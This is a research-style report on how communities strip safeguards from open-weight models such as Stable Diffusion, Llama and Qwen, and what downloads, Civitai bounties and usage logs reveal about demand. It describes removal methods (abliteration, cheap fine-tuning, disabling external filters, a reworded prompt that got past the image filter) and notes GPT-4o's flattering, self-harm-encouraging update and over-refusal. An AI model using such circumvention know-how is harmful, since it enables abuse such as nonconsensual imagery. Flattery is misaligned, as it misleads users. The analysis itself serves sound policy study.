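# How user demand decides which safeguards open-source communities remove first

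## Open-weight safeguards and how demand to remove them is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download, run privately and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users can reach it only through a service. Developers of both kinds add safeguards, which are features of a model, its software or its distribution meant to prevent harmful use. If one person removes a safeguard from an open-weight model and shares the result, anyone who wants that version can use it. Hobbyists, companies and criminals have done this many times since 2022. It is hard to establish whether they first removed the restrictions that most users disliked or just the ones that were easy to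 remove.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer no longer controls that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people and programs download over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where people publish and download models). If OpenAI deleted its own page, existing copies would still work, and a patch would reach only those who chose to install it. Because the model runs on users' machines rather than OpenAI's servers, OpenAI also cannot spot misuse or close an abuser's account.

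### What each safeguard costs to remove

The easiest safeguard to remove is an external filter, separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Casper and colleagues think such filters are well worth releasing with a model, but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. An approval prompt is about as easy to remove. It makes a software agent, a program that lets a model run commands or edit files, ask its user before it acts, and whoever runs the agent decides whether to keep the prompt. Filters and approval prompts both sit outside the model's parameters, so a person can switch one off without publishing a modified model that researchers could count.

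Refusal training, which follows the main phase of training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. The resulting behavior is stored in the model's parameters, so removing it means changing them. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have consistently done this with brief further training, even where the developers had designed the refusal training to resist tampering. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Refusal training also creates some of the demand for its own removal through over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This gives people with no bad purpose a reason to want the refusals gone.

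With training-data filtering, the developer leaves material out so that the model never learns it, and anyone undoing the safeguard has to supply the missing knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, rank strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, needing orders of magnitude more computation to undo than refusal training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that it adds much resistance. Even Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of undoing it at under $100 for a language model of 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the one in the $200 example, provided that someone already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. At hobbyist scale, then, these safeguards differ more in the data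 and skill needed to remove them than in the cost. Developers also cannot filter everything. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering held up best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity.

Licences and hub rules restrict distribution without changing the model itself. Many developers attach an acceptable use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that these policies list the content users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. Some developers also make users log in and accept terms before downloading, but Sokhansanj points out that copies hosted by third parties do not necessarily keep that requirement.

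Model hubs made their rules in response to incidents. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face in 2022. The company had no content policy that fitted the case, so its chief executive first offered to keep the model up with more warnings and fewer convenience features, and staff later blocked access. Hugging Face now bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals is not obviously designed for either purpose. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in October 2026 the hub took down one model marketed for offensive hacking but left up other unrestricted models by the same maker. Users can also work around even a firmly enforced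 ban. After Civitai, a hub for image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to save the models and upload them again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### How people modify a model

A fine-tune is a version of a model that someone has trained further on new examples. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the most common technique, is a small add-on file that changes a model's output without replacing the model. Abliteration edits a model's parameters, without retraining, to suppress its tendency to refuse. "Uncensored model" is the community's term for any version whose refusals someone has deliberately reduced. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user words a request to trick an unmodified model. A developer's patch may stop a jailbreak from working, but it does not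 restore the refusals of an uncensored model.

Most of these versions are then repackaged, usually by someone other than the person who removed the refusals. Repackaging means republishing the model in a compressed format that runs on ordinary computers, usually with a small loss of quality. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research firm 10a Labs traced the uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 and found that only 24% of their producers also repackaged models.

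Refusal training covers many subjects, and a change that suppresses refusals in general lifts the restrictions on all of them together. This bundled removal complicates any argument from demand. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to write violent fiction also gets a model that will answer questions about fraud, and the download record is the same whichever of the two the person wanted.

### Three meanings of "removed first"

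A safeguard can be the first removed because it has the shortest time to first removal, which is the interval between a model's release and the first public version without that safeguard. It can also be first because it is missing from the largest number of modified versions, or because the largest number of people use a model without it.

Different measures of demand can give different results. In data from 10a Labs, one account published 192 original uncensored models, which other people repackaged roughly 1,800 times, a disproportionate number. Yet that account's models powered only 109 of the 1,643 public applications that the firm found, while a different family of uncensored models powered 30%, chiefly because a popular program for running models at home offers that family by default. The measures can differ even more when safeguards are removed together. If one uploader suppressed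 all refusals at once, a restriction on weapons questions might fall within a day of a model's release, even though hardly anyone might ever ask the new version about weapons.

Time to first removal is also flawed because it is based on publication dates. It misses earlier private removals and early versions that a hub or their maker has since deleted.

### What the measures of demand leave out

Downloads are the most common measure of demand and the most misleading. Hugging Face counts each request for one of certain files as a download (*Models Download Stats*), so someone who copies a whole set of repackaged files adds one to the count for each file. Its *Publisher Analytics* page says the figures are "not deduplicated by user". According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), bots and automated software tests inflate the totals, while a company that downloads a model once and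 serves it to thousands of customers counts as one download. Some repositories hide their counts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and the "likes" that logged-in users give, which suggests that downloads do not track popularity closely.

Better data make download counts somewhat more reliable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count one download per user per day. It also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses. Even cleaned data don't settle whom to credit for a download. In the year to August 2025, the account with the largest share of downloads of new models, 16.4%, belonged to a community that repackages other developers' models for home computers. Those downloads could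 be counted as demand for the original models or for convenient files.

Requests are a more direct record of what users want. On some hubs, users can pay to have a model made, as with Civitai's "bounties", and the payment shows how strongly they want it. But paid requests leave out people who cannot or will not pay, and those who can make the model themselves. Requests for repackaging are free and therefore more numerous. The busiest repackager in 10a Labs' data runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, and 80% of its output consists of uncensored models. Finished copies are weaker evidence than requests. Another leading repackager has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 6% are uncensored, but its copies are almost no evidence of demand because it seems to convert nearly everything.

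Applications built on a model show that someone put effort into using it, but they also reflect which tools were easy to install. In the 10a Labs study, 43% of the applications mention one program for running models locally, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The study covers only public code, and a public project may have no users besides its author. Projects for sexual role-play and storytelling averaged 3.7 stars, which users give to show approval.

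Usage logs should be the best evidence of demand because they record what people do, but the largest public study of them leaves out people who run modified models on their own machines. This is its most serious gap here, since those people are presumably the ones who most wanted the restrictions gone. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Role-play, a category that includes material labelled "adult", made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed there. Because this figure measures text rather than people, one person with a very long story outweighs dozens with short questions. The researchers saw no conversations and relied on software that had sorted a sample of about 0.25%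 of them by topic, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, and so have a commercial interest in the market they describe.

To measure demand, researchers must first find the modified models, which they mostly do by searching for keywords. Sokhansanj searched for repositories with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also "roleplay", which describes a use rather than the removal of safeguards. Any finding from that collection that role-play is popular among uncensored models would therefore partly reflect the choice of search terms. 10a Labs used 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and had a language model sort the results. The model rejected 30% of them as false positives, and nobody checked the sorting by hand. Both methods find only models that their makers chose to label. In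 *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead started from a small labelled set and followed the links between models and the data used to train them. They found over 11,000 uncensored models, compared with 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's search. The two studies used different inclusion criteria, so the difference doesn't measure the number of unlabelled models, but it suggests that searching by label misses many.

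### Rival explanations

When a community removes a restriction from a new model within days, the natural interpretation is that many users wanted it gone. If so, we would expect complaints and requests before the removal and heavy use of the modified model after it. Among restrictions that are equally hard to remove, we would also expect the most resented to go first.

Easier removal could also produce a surge in uncensored models without a matching rise in demand. 10a Labs found that a tool that automated abliteration accounted for 55.5% of new uncensored originals in November 2025, its first month. Monthly output rose from about 89 originals before the tool to about 338 after it, and demand is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled that autumn. But applications had begun to multiply in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared, as local installation got easier. Easier removal therefore explains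 the growth in the number of models better than the growth in their use.

The number of uncensored versions also depends on the popularity of the base model, the original that people modify, because a widely used model attracts more modifications of every kind. Chinese models supplied 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this rise mainly to Qwen being so widely used, so it does not necessarily reflect greater demand to remove Chinese restrictions. Lambert and Brand's figures are consistent with that explanation, with Qwen's share of all new fine-tunes and adapters rising from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A count of uncensored versions is therefore a poor measure of demand unless it is divided by the count of all versions.

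Alternatively, a few determined people may be enough to remove a safeguard. In the 10a Labs data, 22 accounts made 31% of the uncensored originals, and three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Because nobody can recall a published copy, one capable enthusiast can end a restriction that almost no one else minded. If so, time to first removal reflects the motivation of the most motivated person in the community rather than that of the typical user.

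These explanations are not fully independent, because demand can affect how hard a safeguard is to remove. People write removal tools because they or others want something removed, so a safeguard may be easy to remove today because people wanted it gone a year ago. The most informative comparisons are therefore between safeguards that are about equally hard to remove. If users remove one and keep the other, ease of removal cannot be the reason.

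## Stable Diffusion's image filter and filtered training data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images, on 22 August 2022. It came with an external filter for sexual images and an invisible watermark. Both were separate from the model's parameters, so users could remove either with almost no effort. In November the company released version 2.0, for which it had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Largely the same community faced all three safeguards within a few months, which makes the case a good early test of whether demand or the effort required decides what people remove.

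### How soon the filter and the watermark went

Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August and made the model public 12 days later. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developers added the filter only three days before the public release. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the filter was meant to remove images the user might not want, and users could readily adjust it. On that account, anyone who wanted such images had no reason to keep it. One of the model's creators, Esser (2022), described the filter in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* as a way to make explicit images less likely, and the watermark as a way to help viewers recognise machine-made images.

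Users could switch the filter off from the start, as TechCrunch reported on 24 August in an article quoted by Mind Matters (2022). The article also said that the model had leaked on the message board 4chan and that people were already using it to make pornography and nude pictures of celebrities. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a tutorial from the same month on removing the filter "in 5 seconds". A tutorial is not a modified version of the model, but when the filter is external, it also lets users run the model without it. If the tutorial counts as a removal, the time to first removal was at most nine days, and probably less, since the tutorial's author is unlikely to have been the first to try.

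Community versions soon routinely omitted the filter. Programmers published modified copies of the official software, called forks, and *Awesome Stable-Diffusion*, an early directory, noted that "most forks seem to remove the Safety Classifier". The directory is undated, but it lists version 1.4 as the latest model, so it was probably written before version 1.5 came out in October, within two months of the release. Some alternatives to the official software appeared even earlier. The documentation of one popular interface, *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), goes back to 22 August, the day of the release, but it does not show whether the first version had the filter.

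This doesn't show that most users of these forks wanted sexual images. The compilers recommended the forks because they ran faster, needed less memory or had a graphical interface, and they mentioned the missing filter as a possible drawback for anyone running a chatbot. Someone with a modest home computer could choose a fork for its low memory use and lose the filter without thinking about it. Leaving out the filter also made the forks slightly faster, because it was itself a model that the computer had to load. The technology site Stealth Optional mentions savings in both memory and time.

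Fork makers seem to have removed the watermark mostly as a by-product of removing the filter. Stealth Optional describes a fork whose maker removed the filter together with what the site calls "unnecessary watermarking", which suggests indifference to the watermark more than resentment. The developers of InvokeAI, a large fork, kept the watermark as an optional mode and encourage people to turn it on for images they plan to share online. They concede that it makes files somewhat larger and that some users say it degrades the picture, but these are mild complaints. Neither page is dated, so it is unknown how soon the watermark was first removed, and two forks are a small sample. Still, far fewer people seem to have minded the watermark than the filter, and some fork makers removed it anyway or left it off unless the user asked for it, so a safeguard as easy to remove as these two can disappear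 without strong demand.

### What the filter blocked and missed

The filter, by contrast, annoyed many people, including some who did not want sexual images. The developers had not documented it, so Rando and colleagues used the public code to work out how it functioned. The software converted each finished image into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared that list with similar lists for 17 concepts. If the image was too close to any of them, the user got a black picture. The developers had published the numbers for the 17 concepts but not the words behind them, to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues tested likely words, recovering 15 of the concepts exactly and coming very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. Three other concepts described children, and an image that resembled one of those had to pass a stricter test.

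The filter did not block violence or gore, even in images of children, or realistic pictures of real people. It was also unreliable on sexual content, since one reworded request produced explicit images that got past it about half the time. It blocked some harmless pictures too. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter rejected 8 of 15 attempts, but it rejected none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

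Users on Hugging Face reported similar problems. In a thread called *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?* (NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or graphic content), one person reported warnings on prompts about geometric shapes and fractals. Another got a warning on the standard example prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, and a third on a picture of the sun wearing sunglasses. Around November 2022, BasToTheMax complained in *How to disable the NSFW filter?* that the filter had flagged about 75% of their images, from prompts such as "pizza" and "cat". That rate is very unlikely to have been typical, and people asking how to remove a sex filter have an obvious motive to give respectable reasons. But Rando and colleagues confirmed that the filter made errors of this kind, so at least some of the demand for its removal came from people with no interest in what it was meant to block.

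The filter blocked harmless images, the image equivalent of over-refusal, and this led people to remove several safeguards together. A person who switched the filter off to generate fractals also switched off its stricter test for pictures of children.

### Version 2.0 and the backlash

Stability AI said it changed its approach in version 2.0 to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", its founder Emad Mostaque wrote on the chat platform Discord, according to the news site The Decoder. A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, and nothing else in the software prevents this once a user disables the filter. The 1.x versions had learned both. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that Stability AI trained them on LAION-5B, a weakly curated collection of billions of captioned web images that included pornography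 and child sexual abuse material. Before training 2.0, the company used an automatic classifier to remove adult images.

This safeguard took far more computing to install than the old one. Gandikota and colleagues report that training 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The document they cite describes version 1.4, so it is safer to take the figure as the general scale of training such a model from scratch. Stability AI also dropped the external filter, at least by default. The version history of the official 2.0 model on Hugging Face includes a change labelled "disable safety checker". In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, one user who wanted a filter for a Twitter bot noticed that 2.0 came without one and had some trouble adding the old one back.

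The filtered data reduced nudity without eliminating it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and an automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from 1.4 and 417 from 2.0, a drop of about half. The fast.ai user called producing NSFW images with 2.0 "trivial". Yet Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". The two impressions can be reconciled, since the detector counts any exposed body part, while the people who complained presumably wanted explicit images of decent quality.

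Users quickly complained about more than nudity. The Decoder reported accusations of censorship and restricted artistic freedom. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, listed sexual content, celebrities and artists' names among the losses, and suggested that the artists' names mattered most. Users had been typing those names to get a particular style, and this no longer worked well in 2.0. The cause was a new component for interpreting prompts, not the nudity filter. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's component with one trained on LAION's data. The Decoder quoted Mostaque as writing that OpenAI's had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. Treating the whole backlash as demand for pornography would therefore overestimate that demand.

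Stability AI partly gave way within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a new version with "less restrictive dataset filtering". The company explained that the data for 2.0 had improved pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so the model drew people less well. The looser filter still removed adult content, and the change does not seem to have undone the safeguard. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and the later SDXL, found that 1.5 consistently produced sexual images in response to explicit prompts, while 2.1 still held them back, though some got through.

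The developer loosened the filter after hearing the complaints, so nobody in the community had to remove anything. The stated reason was again false positives. Counts of modified models don't include safeguards that demand weakens in this way.

### Retraining the model or staying with the old one

People who wanted sexual images from 2.0 could restore that ability by fine-tuning the model. Mostaque pointed out that adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images, responded to 2.0 with plans to go well beyond a small fine-tune and crowdfund models without restrictions. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models for 2.x tagged NSFW on Civitai.

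However, they found 37,075 for the 1.x versions. Most people who wanted this content did not restore it, since they already had a model that could produce it. Version 1.5 remained popular for years. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of it on Hugging Face in early 2025. Download counts are inflated, but one this high would be unlikely for a model in disuse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that most of the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai derived from either 1.5 or SDXL.

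Kamachee and colleagues see the small number for 2.x as evidence that filtering training data works. The raw counts exaggerate the effect, because people made few modified versions of 2.x for any purpose. For every 100 other models on Civitai, there were about 49 tagged NSFW for 1.x and 20 for 2.x. The number of NSFW models was therefore about 200 times smaller for 2.x, but only about 2.5 times smaller relative to other models. Most of the gap reflects the general unpopularity of 2.x. The missing nudity may have contributed to that unpopularity, if the hobbyists who build tools and adapters stayed with 1.5 and other users stayed for the tools. The loss of artists' names and the need to learn new ways of writing prompts may also have contributed, and the counts can't be used to separate these causes.

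SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, has 19,015 NSFW models on Civitai, or about 69 for every 100 others, the highest ratio of the three generations. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to training on sexual images, although it published no details. *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, however, found that the unmodified SDXL produced fewer sexually explicit images in tests than the earlier versions, including 2.1. If that result holds generally, users supplied much of the sexual content themselves, through fine-tunes and adapters, because SDXL was good enough at everything else to be worth the work.

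Wagner and Cetinic reach a similar conclusion about Civitai as a whole, that cleaning a base model's training data has limited effect once users train their own additions on other images. This seems right for a model that people badly want to use. But few bothered to add the filtered content back to 2.0, because a free alternative that already had it was only a few months old and nearly as good, or better in the eyes of many users. With filtered training data, making a sexual image took a fine-tune instead of a few seconds' work. That is too much work for a casual user, but a hobbyist can do it and everyone else can download the result.

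### Newer image and video models

Later releases suggest that users now make these additions quickly. Black Forest Labs released the image model Flux in August 2024, and by early 2025 Hawkins and colleagues could find over 3,000 variants of it on Hugging Face. They also found that models made to imitate real people, many of them with signs of sexual intent, multiplied faster on Civitai after Flux appeared. Sexual or likeness versions therefore appeared within about five months of release. That is only an upper limit on the time to first removal, because the published counts are totals and don't include dates of first publication. The earliest versions could have appeared within days.

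Alibaba's video model Wan 2.1, released in 2025, is a closer parallel to Stable Diffusion 2.0 because Alibaba also reported filtering the training data. It said it had scored all the data for NSFW content and filtered out what was inappropriate, but it gave no details and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for some. Sexual versions became common within the year. By November 2025, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the NSFW results when Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of it for modified versions of ten popular video models.

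Wan's popularity explains much of this, just as 2.x's unpopularity helped explain the opposite result. Wan also had 41% of the results that were not NSFW, and among finished videos on Civitai it had 94% of the NSFW ones and 91% of the rest. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filtering was not a strong safeguard. It may have been weak from the start, or users may have trained the missing content back in, as thousands of specialised adapters on Civitai would allow. Telling which would require testing how much sexual content the unmodified model could produce.

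## Paid requests for sexual images and real people on Civitai

Civitai opened in 2022 as a site where users publish image models, adapters, and the pictures they make with them. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Many of its adapters add what a developer left out of a base model, such as the sexual content that Stability AI filtered from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users can also pay one another for such work through "bounties", the earliest of which date from October 2023. The requester describes the picture or model they want, usually adds example images, and offers a reward in Buzz, a site currency that sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more.

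Bounties are the most direct public record of what people ask for, but the record is incomplete because Civitai's rules limited what users could openly request.

### What the bounties asked for

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 bounties that users posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They could collect only bounties still listed on the site, so any that Civitai had already deleted are missing. About 62% of the bounties asked for an adapter and 30% for finished images. An adapter is worth more to the community than a picture because, once its maker publishes it, everyone can use what one person paid for.

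The researchers first counted a bounty as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher, on a scale from PG to XXX. By this measure, 43% of bounties were NSFW. Because a requester can also ask for explicit content in words while showing only innocent pictures, the researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, read the titles, descriptions and images of the remaining bounties. This raised the NSFW share to 48%, compared with 30% for fictional characters, the next largest theme. The weekly NSFW share grew steadily and passed half by September 2024.

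"NSFW" is a broad label here, since Civitai's R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity, and only 17% of the bounties included an image with the top rating. When Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software on the same images, its labels matched Civitai's for 77% of the bounties, or 84% if they treated R as safe. An explicit example image shows only that the requester would accept explicit results, not that they insisted on them. The 48% figure is therefore best read as the share of requests that were open to adult content. The rise over time is more reliable than the 48% figure, unless Civitai changed how it rated images during that period.

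Sexual requests came from more than a handful of enthusiasts. The most active 20% of requesters posted 49% of the NSFW bounties, compared with 53% of the other bounties. By contrast, a few accounts supplied a large share of the uncensored language models that 10a Labs traced. Still, even if every bounty had a different author, fewer than 0.2% of Civitai's registered users would have posted one. Most people who wanted sexual images presumably found a free adapter that already produced them.

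### Price as a measure of demand

Users paid only slightly more for sexual content than for other content. NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, a small gap given that the standard deviation in both groups was over $10. The gap may not reflect a stronger desire for sexual content. NSFW requests made up 69% of the bounties for videos and 56% of those for complete models, and both probably take more work than a still image. This difference in work could explain the whole gap.

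More basically, price is a weak signal here because it depends on supply as well as demand. If many people enjoy making sexual adapters and would do it for nothing, the price stays low however many others want them. The sums were also small. Bounties paid out about $27,000 in total over 15 months, which is a lower bound because some requesters also arranged payments outside the official system. Tips for adapters imitating real people are even less informative. Hawkins and colleagues put them at roughly $1,500 for models with almost 15 million downloads, or about a dollar for every 10,000 downloads.

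Some of the paid trade took place outside Civitai. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, traced a group of 668 image models, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, that were connected through shared links. Nearly all of them led to the same two external documents, a price list of 649 characters and styles that customers could order and a display of 914 completed commissions. That one operation had completed almost a fifth as many commissions as there are bounties in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, and Civitai's records may show none of them. The number of requests is better evidence of demand than the price, but both give only a minimum.

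### Requests for real people

Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, about 7% of the total. GPT-4.1 picked the candidates, and a human reviewer checked each one and discarded 23. Of the 323 bounties, 289 were for images or models of women and 31 were for men. Actors were by far the largest professional group. These bounties were concentrated among somewhat fewer requesters than the rest, with the top 20% of requesters posting 56% of them.

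Only 24 of the 323 were NSFW. This count is a poor measure of demand for sexual images of real people, because Civitai allowed only "worksafe" depictions of them and anyone who openly asked for more was breaking the rules. A requester could instead ask for an adapter that reproduced an actor's face, provide non-sexual example pictures, and use the adapter in private for whatever they liked. Ghosh and colleagues may also have missed some real people in the explicit bounties, because the language model refused to process the images and they had to search by text alone.

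People published far more adapters without waiting for a bounty. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Wagner and Cetinic instead used Civitai's own flag for models of real people and counted 33,804, or about 15% of all the site's adapters. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 2,083 such models by hand and found that 96% imitated women. Just 0.1% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nsfw", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy", presumably because it was a safer word to use.

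Not all of the "celebrities" were widely known. More than 1,000 of these models had tags connecting their subjects with Instagram, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where no rule stops anonymous users from asking others to make sexual images of real people. Most of the requests are unpaid. They counted 16,876 requests in 41 days in early 2026, using software that was 95% accurate on a sample. About three quarters were for images of private individuals. Civitai had only 24 requests in 15 months, but the two sites attract different people, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of Civitai's rules. Still, a site that forbids these requests will record fewer of them, so Civitai's bounties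 are close to useless as a measure of demand for this content.

The 4chan figures also show that download counts are biased toward celebrities. An adapter that imitates a film star can attract thousands of users, but one that imitates a classmate interests perhaps one person, who has no reason to publish it. Catalogues of public models will therefore be full of celebrities even if most people who want such images want them of someone they know.

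### Whether Civitai created the demand

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai helped to cultivate user demand. They examined the ratings of 40 million images on the site and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They appear to count everything above PG as NSFW, including revealing clothes, so the 80% is not comparable with the 48% of bounties. They argue that the site's design encouraged the rise. Users could tip creators in Buzz and vote for models to feature in the site's own image generator. Makers had a reason to add popular tags such as "sexy" to get noticed, and a leaderboard ranked those who made celebrity models. Earlier research that both groups cite found that NSFW images drew more engagement than others, and that people who made abusive content often became more prominent.

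This interpretation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A test would need a comparison, such as a period when Civitai had no rewards or a similar site that never had them. The NSFW share could also have risen because of who moved to the site. The main commercial image services refuse sexual requests, so people who want sexual images have a reason to move to Civitai, while people who want landscapes can stay where they are. The share would then rise even if nobody's tastes had changed.

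Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux allow a rough comparison between Civitai and Hugging Face. Models whose names advertised sexual content were about equally common, at 3.9% on Civitai and 4.3% on Hugging Face, but models of real people made up 18.5% on Civitai and 3.8% on Hugging Face. These adapters are no harder to make for one hub than for the other, but the hubs treated them differently. Hugging Face prohibited content showing people without their consent, though it enforced this inconsistently, while Civitai permitted models of real people and ranked their makers.

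This suggests that a hub's rules and rewards strongly influence where people publish models of real people. It does not show that they increase the total number of such models, since the same makers may have chosen the site that suited them better. The samples also differed, because the Civitai one included only adapters. Makers on both hubs could hide a sexual purpose behind a neutral name.

4chan has no Buzz or leaderboard, but requests there still depended on supply. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five sexual images or videos and together posted about a fifth of the material. Requests peaked when the most productive of these users opened new threads. The researchers conclude that such users drive up demand, but the peaks could also appear because people who already wanted images waited to ask until they had a chance of getting them.

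Another 4chan board gives some reason to think that demand needs little encouragement. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) counted 17,702 requests for images there between June and November 2025, of which only 62 were met. Both numbers are rough because their software was only moderately accurate at identifying the purpose of a post, but people evidently kept asking even though they had almost no chance of getting an image. Many probably wanted such images before any platform offered rewards for them. Civitai probably did less to create this demand than to give skilled users a reason to meet it with adapters that anyone could download, though no one has measured how many they would have made without that incentive.

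### Payment companies and the bans

In its first years, Civitai restricted images more than the models that made them. Its rules forbade showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rules did not forbid models that could produce such images. A model could stay on the site as long as its sample images were decent. On bounties for real people, Civitai displayed a notice that only worksafe images were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the bounties that seemed harmless but only 58% of the explicit ones.

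In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people. Such requests continued to appear, and the ban did not cover models that people made without a request. Flux came out the same month, and uploads of "Celebrity" models rose to almost 2,400 in December. The ban had little visible effect on the supply of models of real people, which is unsurprising because so few of them had come from bounties.

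Payment companies had more leverage. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* had earlier reported that the payment firm Stripe was serving Civitai despite its own policy against adult businesses. In April 2025, Civitai responded to pressure from payment companies by banning several sexual themes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site also stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find.

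Despite these concessions, Civitai's card processor cut it off in May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users could not buy Buzz or new memberships by card from the 23rd. On the 22nd the company announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, famous or not, however innocent the content. It described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal within the week.

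Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new rules in the United States and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* noted. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May, which fits the timing, but it concerns intimate images, and Civitai removed harmless portraits as well. The breadth of the ban, the one-week deadline and the company's own explanation suggest that access to payments was the decisive reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a rival hub without Civitai's history, was "temporarily" restricting both pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

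After losing card payments, Civitai stayed open by turning to cryptocurrency, and it went on hosting adult models of invented people. More restrictions followed that summer. UK visitors lost access to the whole site a few days before 31 July, when Stability AI's acceptable use policy began to prohibit sexually explicit output. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its online generator. Copies on people's own computers worked as before.

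By mid-2025, the most popular category of request had largely survived, while a smaller one that exposed Civitai to more legal and financial risk was gone. Users had not lost interest in models of real people. The number of these models was still growing when Hawkins and colleagues stopped counting in December 2024. Civitai tightened its restriction on them against the wishes of many users because it depended on companies those users could not influence, whereas someone who runs a model at home does not depend on those companies.

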